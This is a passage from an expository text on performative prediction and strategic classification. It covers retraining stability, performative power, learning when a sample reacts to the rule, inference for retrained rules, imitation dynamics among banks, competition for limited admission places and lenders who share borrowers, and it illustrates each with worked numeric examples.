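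With N applicants, one person giving up a one-point gain moves the data by 1/N, a jump that is tiny in a large group but still violates the condition. With infinitely many applicants, each giving up at a slightly different cutoff, the change becomes gradual. In the hypothetical college, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and applicants would buy up to 20 points of coaching. Raising the cutoff by h makes a fifth of the applicants buy h more points, and a share of h/100 give up 20 points each. Each effect moves the data by 0.2h, so the sensitivity is about 0.4.

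The infinite model is therefore a reasonable approximation for a college with 10,000 applicants that changes its cutoff by whole points, but a poor one for a class of 40, where one pupil can change the data noticeably. Noise also helps, because if applicants misjudge the cutoff slightly, as in the noisy response model, each one's chance of passing falls gradually as the cutoff rises, and the average data no longer jump.

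### Retraining when the data jump

Some jumps remain in a large population because the institution's own decision creates them. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Two pupils with almost the same prediction can have quite different prospects as a result. Similarly, a lender that refuses loans below a fixed score can treat two applicants with almost the same score differently.

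In Farina and Perdomo's version of retraining, the institution refits its rule to all the data it has ever collected, instead of only the latest round. When it stops, it keeps all the rules it has used and picks one at random whenever it needs one. They prove that this mixture of rules is approximately stable, meaning that no single rule would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so it covers abrupt jumps in their responses and finite lists of applicants.

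The shortfall after T rounds is, on average, at most

(G²/2γ) × (log T + 1)/T

where G limits how steeply the loss changes as the rule changes and γ is the curvature from the earlier theorem. If G²/2γ is 1, a thousand rounds bring the shortfall below 0.008. Each round needs only one new person, drawn at random from those who are living under the current rule. The dimension of the data doesn't appear in the formula, although a larger rule may have a larger G. Farina and Perdomo describe this as the first guarantee for retraining in which the number of people needed doesn't grow exponentially with the dimension.

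The method can be illustrated with the lender whose forecast alternated between 0 and 1 because its borrowers all repaid when the forecast was below one half and all defaulted otherwise. If the lender starts at 0 and then forecasts the average of all outcomes so far, its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They settle around one half, the optimal forecast, although outcomes keep switching between full repayment and total default.

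A stable rule can still be poor, like the cutoff of 5.5 for the four applicants. Choosing a rule at random would also be awkward in practice, since Texas law fixes the formula and a US lender must be able to give its reasons for each refusal.

Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee to data that depend on every rule used so far, as a returning borrower's record does.

### How far a rule can move people

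Whether an institution needs any of this depends on how much its rule changes people's data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed performative power as a measure of this. They had digital platforms and competition law in mind, but the definition fits a lender equally well. Fix a set U of people and a set F of rules the institution could use. Let z(u) be person u's current data and z_f(u) the data that person would have under rule f. Performative power is

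P = the largest value, over all f in F, of the average over U of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

The four applicants' scores are 1 point apart. If distance is measured in score points and the college can choose any single cutoff, at most one applicant moves, by at most 1 point, so P is 0.25. If the college could set a separate cutoff for each applicant, it could place each one exactly 1 point above that applicant's score. All four would then move by 1 point, and P would be 1. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that the ability to personalise decisions increases performative power.

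The measure counts each person's change, so the two borrowers who exchanged levels of credit use would both add to it. It also bounds what an institution loses by ignoring the response. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in a person's data. Under any rule, people's data differ from their current data by at most P on average, so the data under any two rules differ by at most 2P on average. An institution that judges every possible rule on the data from one past rule therefore misjudges each rule's loss by at most 2LP. If it picks the rule that looks best, its loss is at most 4LP higher than under the performatively optimal rule.

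If P is small, ordinary fitting is nearly as good as any other method. If P is large, the institution might gain from predicting or steering applicants' responses, though the bound doesn't show that it would.

Performative power is the largest effect that any possible rule could have, so the measured effect of any one rule is a lower limit on it. The Kenyan app could raise texting by about 29 texts a week by paying one cent a text, so its performative power over texting is at least that large. The FICO emails don't provide such a limit, since they showed borrowers their scores without changing how the company computed them.

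### Learning from people who react

Performative power describes a fixed group, but an institution usually wants a rule for people outside the group it learned from, and both groups may respond to it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the rule changes the behaviour of the sample, the wider population or both.

A lender changes its sample when it shows a new score only to the customers in a pilot, and it changes the population when it trains on old records and then publishes the score. It changes both if it pilots the score, retrains on the same customers and then launches it for everyone. Unlike in the earlier finite-sample theorem, the lender draws its n people once and keeps them. Their data in each round depend on the rule and on their data in the previous round, as in an extension of performative prediction that Brown,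 Hod and Kalemaj proposed in 2022.

The central quantity is the response rate m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in any one round. Rodemann and colleagues first consider a sample that reacts and a population that doesn't. They bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained rule does on the population than the best rule of the same form. With high probability, and for a loss and a response that meet smoothness conditions like those in the original theory, the excess risk is at most the sum of three terms:

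1. a sampling term, which shrinks as n grows, although slowly when the data have many dimensions;
2. a response term, L × Lₐ × D × S × (m/n)^(1/p);
3. a term for the variety of rules the institution can choose from, which shrinks like 1/√n.

In the response term, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, Lₐ limits how far the fitted rule moves when the data move, and D is the largest possible distance between two people's data. The exponent p depends on the measure of distance between distributions and is 1 for the earth mover's distance. S accounts for retraining. If the institution fits its rule T times, S = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−2), where r = ε(1 + Lₐ). The first fit uses data from before anyone reacted, so S is 0 when T is 1.

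Whether retraining amplifies the problem depends on r. S never exceeds 2 if r is 0.5, grows by one with each further fit if r is 1, and reaches 15 by the fifth fit if r is 2.

More data alone can't remove the response term. If 1,000 of a lender's 10,000 customers react, the share who react, m/n, is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 if 10,000 of 100,000 react. For a fixed number of rounds, the bound goes to zero only if this share also goes to zero. Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

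When the population reacts too, the lender also needs to know what share of it will react. Rodemann and colleagues estimate this from the share in the sample, with a margin for chance. Their estimate relies on the assumption that the sample is a random draw from the population. A lender's existing customers aren't a random draw from its future applicants, because the lender chose them.

In the worst case, the lender's pilot customers and the wider population react in opposite ways. Suppose the pilot customers behave as the model predicts, so that those it rates as risky pay more and default more often, and the model looks excellent. After the public launch, other people with poor ratings respond by cutting their spending, and they repay. Each time the lender retrains on the pilot group, it becomes more confident in a model that is wrong about the wider population.

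The practical advice is to keep the first rule, which the lender fitted before anyone reacted, and to use later data only to estimate how many people react. The first rule has the tightest guarantee, and several rounds of data give a more precise estimate of the response than one. A retrained rule can still be more accurate despite its weaker guarantee. In the loan example, retraining lowered the performative risk from 0.2020 to 0.2006, but the lender there saw the whole population react, whereas Rodemann and colleagues allow any response within the limits they set.

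The illustrations of the bounds use a 2 percent sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. The model uses 28 features to predict whether a job seeker will stay unemployed. Job centres can use such predictions to decide who gets training, and if the training works, the prediction changes the outcome. The first illustration covers 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, a response rate of 3 percent.

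For a model refitted on the changed data, the loss on the population exceeds the loss on the sample by at most about 0.3, with 95 percent confidence. The sampling term contributes 0.01 of this and the response term 0.29. The bound is loose, because a model that gives everyone an even chance has a loss of about 0.69 on the same scale. It also only illustrates a response to predictions, because the records don't contain past predictions. The 1,816 people stand in for those who would have reacted, and their data could have changed for any reason.

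The second illustration simulates the response using 41,585 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The researchers assigned training to the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk, then 2 percent, and so on up to 50 percent, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The bound on the gap between sample and population grew as more people received training, so a job centre that trains more people has a weaker guarantee for its next model. The bound does not measure whether the training is worth giving.

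### Confidence in a retrained rule

Bounds like these are wide because they hold for any response within broad limits. Another approach is to assume that the data change smoothly with the rule and calculate how uncertain a retrained rule is. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) does this for an institution that draws n fresh people in each round. It extends work that some of the same researchers published in 2025.

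The error in each new rule has two parts. The latest sample is finite, so the fit is slightly off. The previous rule was also slightly off, so it produced slightly different data from those that the ideal sequence of rules would have produced. Gao and colleagues prove that the total error approximately follows a bell curve when n is large, and they show how its variance passes from round to round. For a rule with a single weight, the formula is

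Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + Σ

Here Vₜ is n times the variance of the error in round t, and Σ is the variance from the current round's sample. The number g is how much the refitted rule moves when the deployed rule moves by one unit.

In the loan example g is 0.1, so inherited error adds only about 1 percent to the variance. If g were 0.8 and Σ stayed constant, the variance would approach 2.8 times Σ. Then, if a lender ignored the inherited error, its 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the right value only about 76 percent of the time.

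To use the formula, the institution must estimate g. Gao and colleagues propose deploying slightly altered versions of the rule, one for each weight, and comparing the resulting data. This method resembles the Kenyan experiment, which varied the payments at random. A credit score with dozens of weights would need dozens of small experiments in every round.

The estimates are far more precise than the 2020 theorem implied. With n people per round and m-dimensional data, the old error bound shrinks like n^(−1/m), while the new intervals shrink like n^(−1/2). For 10,000 people and ten dimensions, these factors are about 0.4 and 0.01. Ignoring constants, reducing the factor to 0.1 takes 10¹⁰ people under the old bound and 100 under the new result. The new result, however, is an approximation for large n and requires the probability of each possible record to change smoothly with the rule.

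Gao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lending market. Higher interest rates put off low-risk borrowers more than high-risk ones, so the lender's rates change who applies. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 2,000 new records in each round. Their intervals contained the stable rule at least as often as intended. Ordinary intervals, calculated after fitting the rule once, missed it much too often because they were centred on a rule that retraining would change. Ignoring inherited error made almost no difference when the response was mild, but mattered when it was strong.

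Two other papers from 2026 extend this kind of analysis. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* covers several institutions whose rules jointly shape the data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* concerns conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely outcomes instead of a single forecast. The paper's procedure discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting rule, and averages the rules from later rounds to reduce sampling noise.

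These methods are for inference from samples, whereas a college with a complete list of applicants can compute this year's performative risk exactly once it knows everyone's outcome. The college is still uncertain about how the same people would have behaved under another rule and who will apply next year. Perfect responses to a cutoff also violate the smoothness assumption, as the example with four applicants shows, so the intervals don't carry over directly.

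### Chance in small groups

Population size also matters in the model by Couto and colleagues, where applicants and institutions learn by imitation instead of calculating best responses. From time to time, one of them compares its results with those of another member of its group and is more likely to copy that member if it is doing better. Occasionally, one switches strategy at random. In an infinite population these chance events average out, but in a small one a single random switch can spread to everyone.

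Each institution, such as a bank, sets a medium or high cutoff. Good applicants, who would repay, already pass the medium cutoff and can pass the high one with effort. Bad applicants can pass the medium cutoff by faking a better record, which takes little effort, or put in more effort and improve enough to repay. A bank gains 15 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one, so if bad applicants fake, a medium cutoff is profitable only when more than 77 percent of applicants are good.

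With 100 banks and 100 applicants of each type, the model is nearly always in a state where banks set high cutoffs, good applicants spend resources to meet them, and bad applicants try to fake their way past them and fail. If the medium cutoff could detect faking, the usual state would be much better, with banks setting medium cutoffs, good applicants spending nothing extra and bad ones improving. Both results match an earlier model with infinite populations.

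The match no longer holds with only 10 banks and 290 applicants. Even when the medium cutoff detects faking, the state with high cutoffs now appears about 14 percent of the time. Each bank is a tenth of the market, so if one raises its cutoff by accident, the others can copy it before the change dies out. Good applicants then start spending resources to meet the high cutoffs, and bad applicants go back to faking, since improving no longer gets them a loan.

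Having fewer banks doesn't always make the outcome worse. In a small group, fewer banks change their cutoffs by accident, and a change back to medium cutoffs can spread just as easily. When 80 percent of applicants are good and the medium cutoff can't detect faking, the state with high cutoffs is most common with about 30 banks among the 300 players, and becomes rarer with fewer banks.

Couto and colleagues chose the payoffs and the copying rule, so the 14 percent describes their model and is not an estimate for any lending market. In the model, banks lend to everyone who passes, so no applicant's result depends on how many others pass.

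## Competition for places and among lenders

When a college has a fixed number of places, applicants respond to each other as well as to the decision rule. Even a complete list of applicants and a rule that never changes aren't enough for the college to predict the scores it will receive.

### One place and two applicants

Suppose a college has one place and gives it to the applicant with the higher score. Without preparing, A would score 80 and B would score 75. Preparation adds 10 points to either score and costs a quarter of what the place is worth. If the place is worth 1, the two end up with these amounts:

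| | B does not prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| A does not prepare | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 0.75 |
| A prepares | A 0.75, B 0 | A 0.75, B −0.25 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If neither prepares, B can win 85 to 80 by preparing. A then does better to prepare as well and win 90 to 85. B's preparation is then wasted, so B stops. A no longer needs to prepare either, and they are back where they started.

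The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each applicant prepares with a probability that makes the other indifferent between preparing and not preparing. If A prepares with probability p, B's expected gain from preparing is 0.75(1 − p) − 0.25p, or 0.75 − p, which is zero when p is 0.75. If B prepares with probability q, A gets 0.75 by preparing and 1 − q by not preparing, and these are equal when q is 0.25. B wins only by preparing when A doesn't, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or one in sixteen.

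The winning score is therefore 90 with probability 3/4, 80 with probability 3/16 and 85 with probability 1/16, even though the rule and the applicants stay the same. Together, the applicants spend an average of a quarter of the place's value on preparation. On average, B does no better than if nobody could prepare, and A does worse. If the college had room for everyone who scored at least 80, A would get in without preparing, B would prepare, and neither applicant's decision would depend on the other's.

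If preparation costs a fraction c of the place's value, A prepares with probability 1 − c and B with probability c, so B wins with probability c². B wins one time in four when c is a half and one time in a hundred when c is a tenth. A low cost protects A, the stronger applicant, who then nearly always prepares.

### When equal costs leave the order unchanged

These chance reversals can disappear when there are many applicants. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models so many applicants that no single person affects anyone else's rank. An applicant's score is their skill multiplied by an amount that grows with effort, and a given level of effort is equally hard for everyone. The college sets a probability of admission for each rank, and these probabilities must average to the share of applicants it has room for.

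Liu and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, applicants have the same chance of admission as their rank before any effort would have given them. A stronger applicant can reach any given score with less effort than a weaker one, so any score worth reaching for the weaker applicant is worth at least as much to the stronger. The college therefore admits the same people as if nobody had responded. In the game between Jury and Contestant, by contrast, the institution has to set a higher cutoff to allow for gaming.

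Applicants' effort can still use up much of what the places are worth to them. In one example, Liu and colleagues let skill rise evenly with rank, make the score proportional to the square root of effort, and set the cost of effort equal to its square. If the college admits the top 20 percent, those admitted must keep others out by reaching the score that someone just below the line could reach with effort that costs as much as a place is worth. The effort therefore costs the last person admitted nearly the full value of a place, and the best applicant 41 percent of it. The total cost to applicants is about 65 percent of what the places are worth to them.

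If the college instead holds a lottery among the top 40 percent, with an even chance for each, this share falls to about 39 percent, and the average score of those it admits falls by 37 percent. Applicants do best under a pure lottery, where effort is useless. A college that wants the highest scores does better with a plain cutoff than with any lottery this simple. But it can sometimes do better still with three levels of admission probability, which give exceptionally skilled applicants a reason to compete with each other.

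The order of applicants can change when the score combines several skills. Suppose a college gives mathematics and English equal weight. One applicant has a skill of 60 in both, for an average of 60, and another has 90 in mathematics and 20 in English, for an average of 55. If an hour of work raises the score in a subject in proportion to the applicant's skill in it, the second applicant works only on mathematics. They gain 50% more from each hour than the first applicant gains in either subject, so they can finish ahead.

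Unequal circumstances also change how applicants rank. When Liu and colleagues let applicants from better-resourced backgrounds score higher for the same skill and effort, some disadvantaged applicants lost places they would otherwise have won, and others had to work harder to keep theirs. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) assumes no initial ranking, so a candidate's score depends only on effort and chance. Groups differ in how burdensome effort is for them and in how noisy their scores are.

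The Kenyan experiment and the school transfers in Chile suggest that real applicants' costs are unequal. The result that effort preserves applicants' order is therefore best read as a benchmark. Liu and colleagues did not test it on data.

### A cutoff that responds to last year's cutoff

In Sahoo and Wager's model, applicants differ in their starting marks and in how easily they can raise them. A college publishes fixed weights for grades and test scores and admits a fixed share of applicants. If that share is 30 percent, each year's cutoff is the 70th percentile of that year's weighted scores. Applicants know the weights and last year's cutoff, and each balances the chance of passing that cutoff against the effort of raising their marks. Their combined responses determine this year's cutoff.

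If applicants controlled their marks exactly, the college might have no stable cutoff, as in the earlier examples of perfect responses. Sahoo and Wager therefore add luck, because a student can decide how long to study but not what mark to get. Luck changes each mark by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, so a small rise in the cutoff changes each student's plans only a little.

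The amount of luck required depends on α, which measures how fast the cost of each extra point rises:

- If σ² is greater than 1/(α√(2πe)), there is exactly one equilibrium cutoff for each set of weights.
- If σ² is greater than 2/(α√(2πe)), the yearly cutoff also approaches this equilibrium from any starting point.

An extra point of effort improves a student's chance of admission by an amount that depends on how far from the cutoff the student is aiming. This gain changes by at most 1/(σ²√(2πe)) per point. The first condition requires the cost of each extra point to rise faster than that, which gives the student a single best choice. The stricter condition ensures that a one-point rise in the cutoff changes a student's target score by less than one point.

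Suppose that raising a score by d points costs ½αd² and that a 10-point rise costs half of what a place is worth, so α is 0.01. Luck must then have a standard deviation of at least 4.9 points to guarantee a single equilibrium, and at least 7 points to guarantee that the cutoff settles. The theorem also assumes finitely many types of applicant and that nobody's best choice is at either end of the scale. The second assumption would fail for a test on which many applicants aim for the maximum mark.

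### How many applicants make the cutoff settle

The equilibrium above is a mean-field equilibrium, the steady state of a model with infinitely many applicants. When the college draws n new applicants at random each year, its cutoff keeps moving, because each year's group differs by chance. Sahoo and Wager prove that the cutoff ends up close to the mean-field equilibrium, and closer when there are more applicants. To be within a given distance of it in year t with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

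n ≥ log(4t/δ)/(2M²)

as long as enough years have passed for the effect of the starting cutoff to fade. M is the smallest share of applicants who score within a narrow band just above or just below the cutoff. The band is narrower if the college wants more precision.

Suppose a one-point change in one year's cutoff moves the next year's by at most half a point, and the first cutoff is 20 points from equilibrium. Suppose also that at least 5 percent of applicants always score within one point above the cutoff, and at least another 5 percent within one point below. Then about 1,200 applicants a year are enough for the fourth year's cutoff to be within 4 points of equilibrium with 95 percent probability.

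The calculation assumes that applicants ignore their own effect on the cutoff. This assumption is reasonable with 1,200 applicants, but not when two people compete for one place. The model also draws new people every year, so it describes a finite sample rather than a finite population.

### Choosing weights when the cutoff moves

The college wants the weights that bring it the best students once the cutoff has settled. Changing a weight directly affects who scores well and how applicants respond, and it also moves the cutoff. Sahoo and Wager estimate both effects by randomly raising or lowering the weights they announce to each applicant by small amounts, and by announcing a small random bonus or penalty to each applicant's score. These changes average out to zero, so they barely disturb the equilibrium. Regressing applicants' outcomes on the random changes to the weights then gives the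 direct effect.

Changing the weights can also move the cutoff, and applicants respond to that too. Suppose a change would lift an extra 2 percent of applicants above the current cutoff, and the college has no room for them. With 1 percent of applicants in each one-point band above the cutoff, raising it by 2 points would be enough if nobody reacted. But a higher cutoff leads some applicants to try harder. If each point of increase brings half a percent of applicants back above the cutoff, it has to rise by 4 points.

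Sahoo and Wager prove that the estimates approach the true effects as the number of applicants grows and the random changes shrink. The proof doesn't show that a college could treat applicants this way. Many would object to a rule that differs even slightly from person to person, and applicants would have to notice such small differences to respond to them.

### A test with student records and assumed responses

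The main experiment uses records of 14,915 students from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, a US study that followed eighth graders into early adulthood. The features are four standardised test scores and average grades in five subjects. The records show the marks students got, but not what they would have got without extra effort or how hard that effort was for them. Sahoo and Wager assumed that test scores were equally easy for everyone to raise, and that grades were harder to raise, especially for students of lower socioeconomic status. They also assumed that the students had already responded to a rule that weighted all nine marks equally, and used this to work out each student's marks before any response.

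They grouped the students into eight types and simulated a million applicants in each round, for a college that could accept 30 percent of them. They compared three methods of choosing the weights and tried three goals for the college. The table gives the average result per applicant, counting rejected applicants as zero.

| Method | Months of later enrolment | Test marks before any response | Lower socioeconomic status |
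|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.63 |
| Allows for responses, treats cutoff as fixed | 5.10 | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| Allows for responses and the moving cutoff | 5.95 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Since the college accepts 30 percent of applicants, the figures in the first column equal about 13, 17 and 20 months per accepted student. The method that allows for the moving cutoff did best on every goal, although the gain for test marks was small. The direct effect of changing a weight was often opposite to its effect through the cutoff, so a college that considers only the direct effect can change its weights too far.

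Some of the chosen weights would be hard to defend in public. The weights for the first goal relied mainly on grades and favoured higher-status students, who tended to stay enrolled longer. The weights for the third goal penalised good grades, because high-status students could raise their grades more easily.

A simpler simulation with made-up data shows why it matters that some applicants can raise their marks more easily than others. Half the applicants start with good marks that are hard to raise, and the other half start with worse marks, one of which they can easily raise. The stronger half got 35 percent of the places when the college scored everyone on that mark alone, and 69 percent when it put most of the weight on the other mark.

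The marks in the main experiment are real, but Sahoo and Wager assumed the responses, as the designers of the credit simulations did. With the costs they assumed, the two conditions require luck with a standard deviation of about 1.1 and 1.6. They used 1.2, which meets only the weaker condition. The cutoff may still settle, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Testing the prediction that cutoffs settle near an equilibrium would require separate data, covering several years of cutoffs from a college that left its weights and number of places unchanged.

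### Advice that everyone follows

Refusal notices and the explanations that European law requires can help an individual applicant get a better decision. Computer scientists call this help recourse when the applicant could realistically make the suggested changes. When places are limited, the advice may stop working if everyone follows it. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, model a fixed pool of candidates from which an institution selects a set share in each round. Rejected candidates improve the features they can change, which raises the standard for the next round.

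The institution in this model scores candidates by how well they match the average profile of those it currently selects. The selected candidates therefore determine both the standard and the direction in which the others try to improve. The process can end in a rule that depends only on features nobody can change, so the candidates not selected have no way to raise their scores.

In Yang and Zhu's example, simulated candidates could raise their score on the GRE, a US entrance test for graduate study, but not their grade average. GRE scores rose steadily for about 20 rounds, then slowed as candidates approached the maximum of 340. Selected candidates never try to improve. In the example with one place, applicant A is stronger than applicant B and prepares three times as often.

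### Decisions that are harder to predict

Limited places make admission harder to predict even if nobody responds to the rule. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) measure this in two ways in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose admission decisions can change when one more person applies. Variability is the number of admitted applicants who could lose their place to a newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is.

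A college that admits everyone above a fixed score has an instability of zero, while one that always fills a fixed number of places has an instability of at least one. If such a college uses a single ranking, its variability is one, because a strong newcomer always displaces the same person, the last one admitted. If it fills half its places by English marks and the rest by mathematics marks, its variability is two, because the person displaced depends on the newcomer's strengths.

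Balanced groups can be much less stable. Suppose a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, runs out of cellists and gives its spare places to bassists. If another cellist applies, the department admits the cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and drops two bassists. One application has changed the department's decisions about three other people.

Dong and colleagues prove that a model that scores each applicant separately and uses a fixed cutoff can reproduce only rules with zero instability. For example, a model trained when the University of Texas at Austin admitted the top 6 percent would wrongly predict a place for a pupil in the top 5.5 percent now that the cutoff is 5 percent. A model that ranks all the new applicants together and fills the available places can reproduce any rule with a single ranking, but not a rule with greater instability or variability.

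They tested this with applicants to 199 New York City high school programmes in 2021 and 2022, when about 58,000 pupils a year used the city's matching system. Most programmes publish their rules, so the researchers could simulate the decisions and hold the rules constant. The simulator reproduced 91.5 percent of the actual decisions for 2021 and 98.8 percent for 2022. They trained a prediction model on the 2021 results of each programme, then replaced more and more of the 2021 applicants with those from 2022.

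For artificial rules without a limit on places, the models' accuracy stayed about the same. With a limit, accuracy fell, even for the 2021 applicants on whom the models had trained, because these applicants now had different competitors. Accuracy barely fell for programmes with a single ranking but fell more for those with several. It was worst for an artificial rule with an instability of five.

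Of the models of limited places in this section, this one has been tested most directly against data. The applicants and the changes between years are real, but the decisions are simulated, and the test treats each programme separately from the rest of the matching system. The researchers deliberately left out strategic behaviour. If applicants also changed their records in response to a rule, predictions would probably be even less accurate.

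New York City tells pupils whether their chance at a programme is low, medium or high. It avoids the problem because it estimates these chances by simulating the published rules instead of learning from past decisions. The estimates could still change who applies. A pupil who drops a programme after seeing a low chance leaves slightly more room for someone else.

### When a few banks set the standard

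Competition among institutions can also make their rules stricter. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025) models firms that choose the difficulty of their entrance tests. In the model, a firm with unlimited places cares about both the number and the quality of the people it admits, so it uses an easier test that mainly removes the weakest. A firm with few places cares only about quality, so it uses a harder test to find the best.

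Banks can also become stricter by chance when there are only a few of them, as in the model by Couto and colleagues. The table shows what a bank and an applicant each gain when a medium cutoff can't detect faking.

| Bank's cutoff | Good applicant, no effort | Good applicant, extra effort | Bad applicant who fakes | Bad applicant who improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Bank 15, applicant 50 | Bank 15, applicant 45 | Bank −50, applicant 49 | Bank 15, applicant 45 |
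| High | Bank 0, applicant 0 | Bank 15, applicant 45 | Bank 0, applicant −1 | Bank 0, applicant −5 |

If the medium cutoff can detect faking, one entry changes, so that the bank gets 0 and the applicant who fakes gets −1. Applicants and banks choose at the same time, so banks, unlike Jury, don't commit to a rule in advance.

A player who compares results with another of the same kind copies the other's choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.02 × d)), where d is how much better the other is doing. If banks use high cutoffs, a good applicant who makes no effort copies one who does with a probability of about 71 percent. A player copies an equally successful one half the time, so chance also affects which choices spread. Random switches are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole group or dies out before the next occurs.

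This explains why high cutoffs can appear with ten banks even when the medium cutoff detects faking. Suppose all the banks use medium cutoffs and every applicant would repay, so each bank earns 15 per applicant. A bank that raises its cutoff by accident earns nothing. The chance that all the others eventually copy this mistake is below one in a trillion with 100 banks and about 2 percent with ten, by the model's formula.

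The return to low cutoffs also depends on chance. Once applicants have adjusted to high cutoffs, with good ones making the extra effort and bad ones faking, either cutoff admits the same people, so a bank gains nothing by lowering its own. A lower cutoff can still spread by chance, with a probability of 10 percent if there are ten banks and 1 percent if there are 100. Ten banks can therefore drift between low and high cutoffs, which is why they spend 14 percent of the time with high ones.

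The effect isn't monotonic, as the earlier peak at about 30 banks shows, and it depends on how profitable good loans are. If 80 percent of applicants are good and a medium cutoff can't detect faking, it pays to use that cutoff when a good loan earns more than 12.5. With 100 banks, the model moves from high to medium cutoffs at around that profit, but with ten banks the profit must be higher. When the medium cutoff can detect faking, the good outcome becomes rarer only once the number of banks falls to about 20.

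No one has tested whether real markets with fewer lenders have stricter cutoffs. A test would have to separate the effect of chance from that of market power, since a dominant lender may have other reasons to be strict. The model also leaves out a basic part of competition, the loss of customers from one bank to another.

### Lenders who share borrowers

Hardt and colleagues point out in their work on performative power that research on strategic classification has mostly studied one institution acting alone. They also consider people who can choose between firms. Having a choice limits what an institution can ask of applicants. At the hypothetical college where admission is worth 2 and each point of coaching costs 0.1, applicants will buy up to 20 points. If another college would admit them without coaching, and a place there is worth 1.5, they will buy at most 5.

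Lenders also affect each other's data. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, in which banks share one pool of customers, have separate pools that every bank's rule affects, or each have a pool that only their own rule affects. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a version of the shared pool in which several predictors forecast the same outcome and their rules jointly change it. Its example is hedge funds, whose trades move the prices they are trying to predict.

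A simplified version can be recast as lending. Suppose a high cash flow predicts repayment with a weight of 1 when no lender uses it. Each lender that relies on cash flow lends more to people who have it, and the extra debt makes them less likely to repay. If every lender uses the weight θ, each one lowers the true weight by 0.08θ. With ten lenders, the true weight is 1 − 0.8θ. Starting from a weight of 1, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.84, then 0.328, and eventually settles at about 0.56. With 15 lenders, each with the same method and influence as before, the true weight is 1 − 1.2θ, and retraining gives −0.2, 1.24 and −0.488, with ever larger swings.

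Piliouras and Yu let each predictor adjust its rule in small steps instead of fully refitting it. If the steps are small enough relative to the predictors' combined influence, the rules converge to a stable point, which in this model also has the lowest total loss. But for any fixed step size, adding enough predictors can produce chaos, meaning that tiny differences in the starting rules lead to very different outcomes. These findings come from proofs and simulations, not market data.

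The Kenyan start-up Moonshot blamed losses on borrowers with several loans, which suggests that shared borrowers are a practical concern. The losses don't show that lenders' rules had made cash flow a worse predictor. Testing this would require records of all of a borrower's loans, including those that lenders don't report to credit bureaus.

Fairness also has to be measured differently when lenders share borrowers. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) models two lenders and borrowers who need only one offer. It therefore measures fairness by the share of reliable borrowers in each group who get at least one offer. Suppose each lender approves 80 percent of the reliable borrowers in both groups. If the lenders' mistakes about one group are independent, 96 percent of its reliable borrowers get an offer. If the lenders refuse the same people in the other group, perhaps because both rely on the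 same credit score, only 80 percent do. A reliable borrower in the second group is then five times as likely to end up without a loan, even though each lender treats the groups equally.
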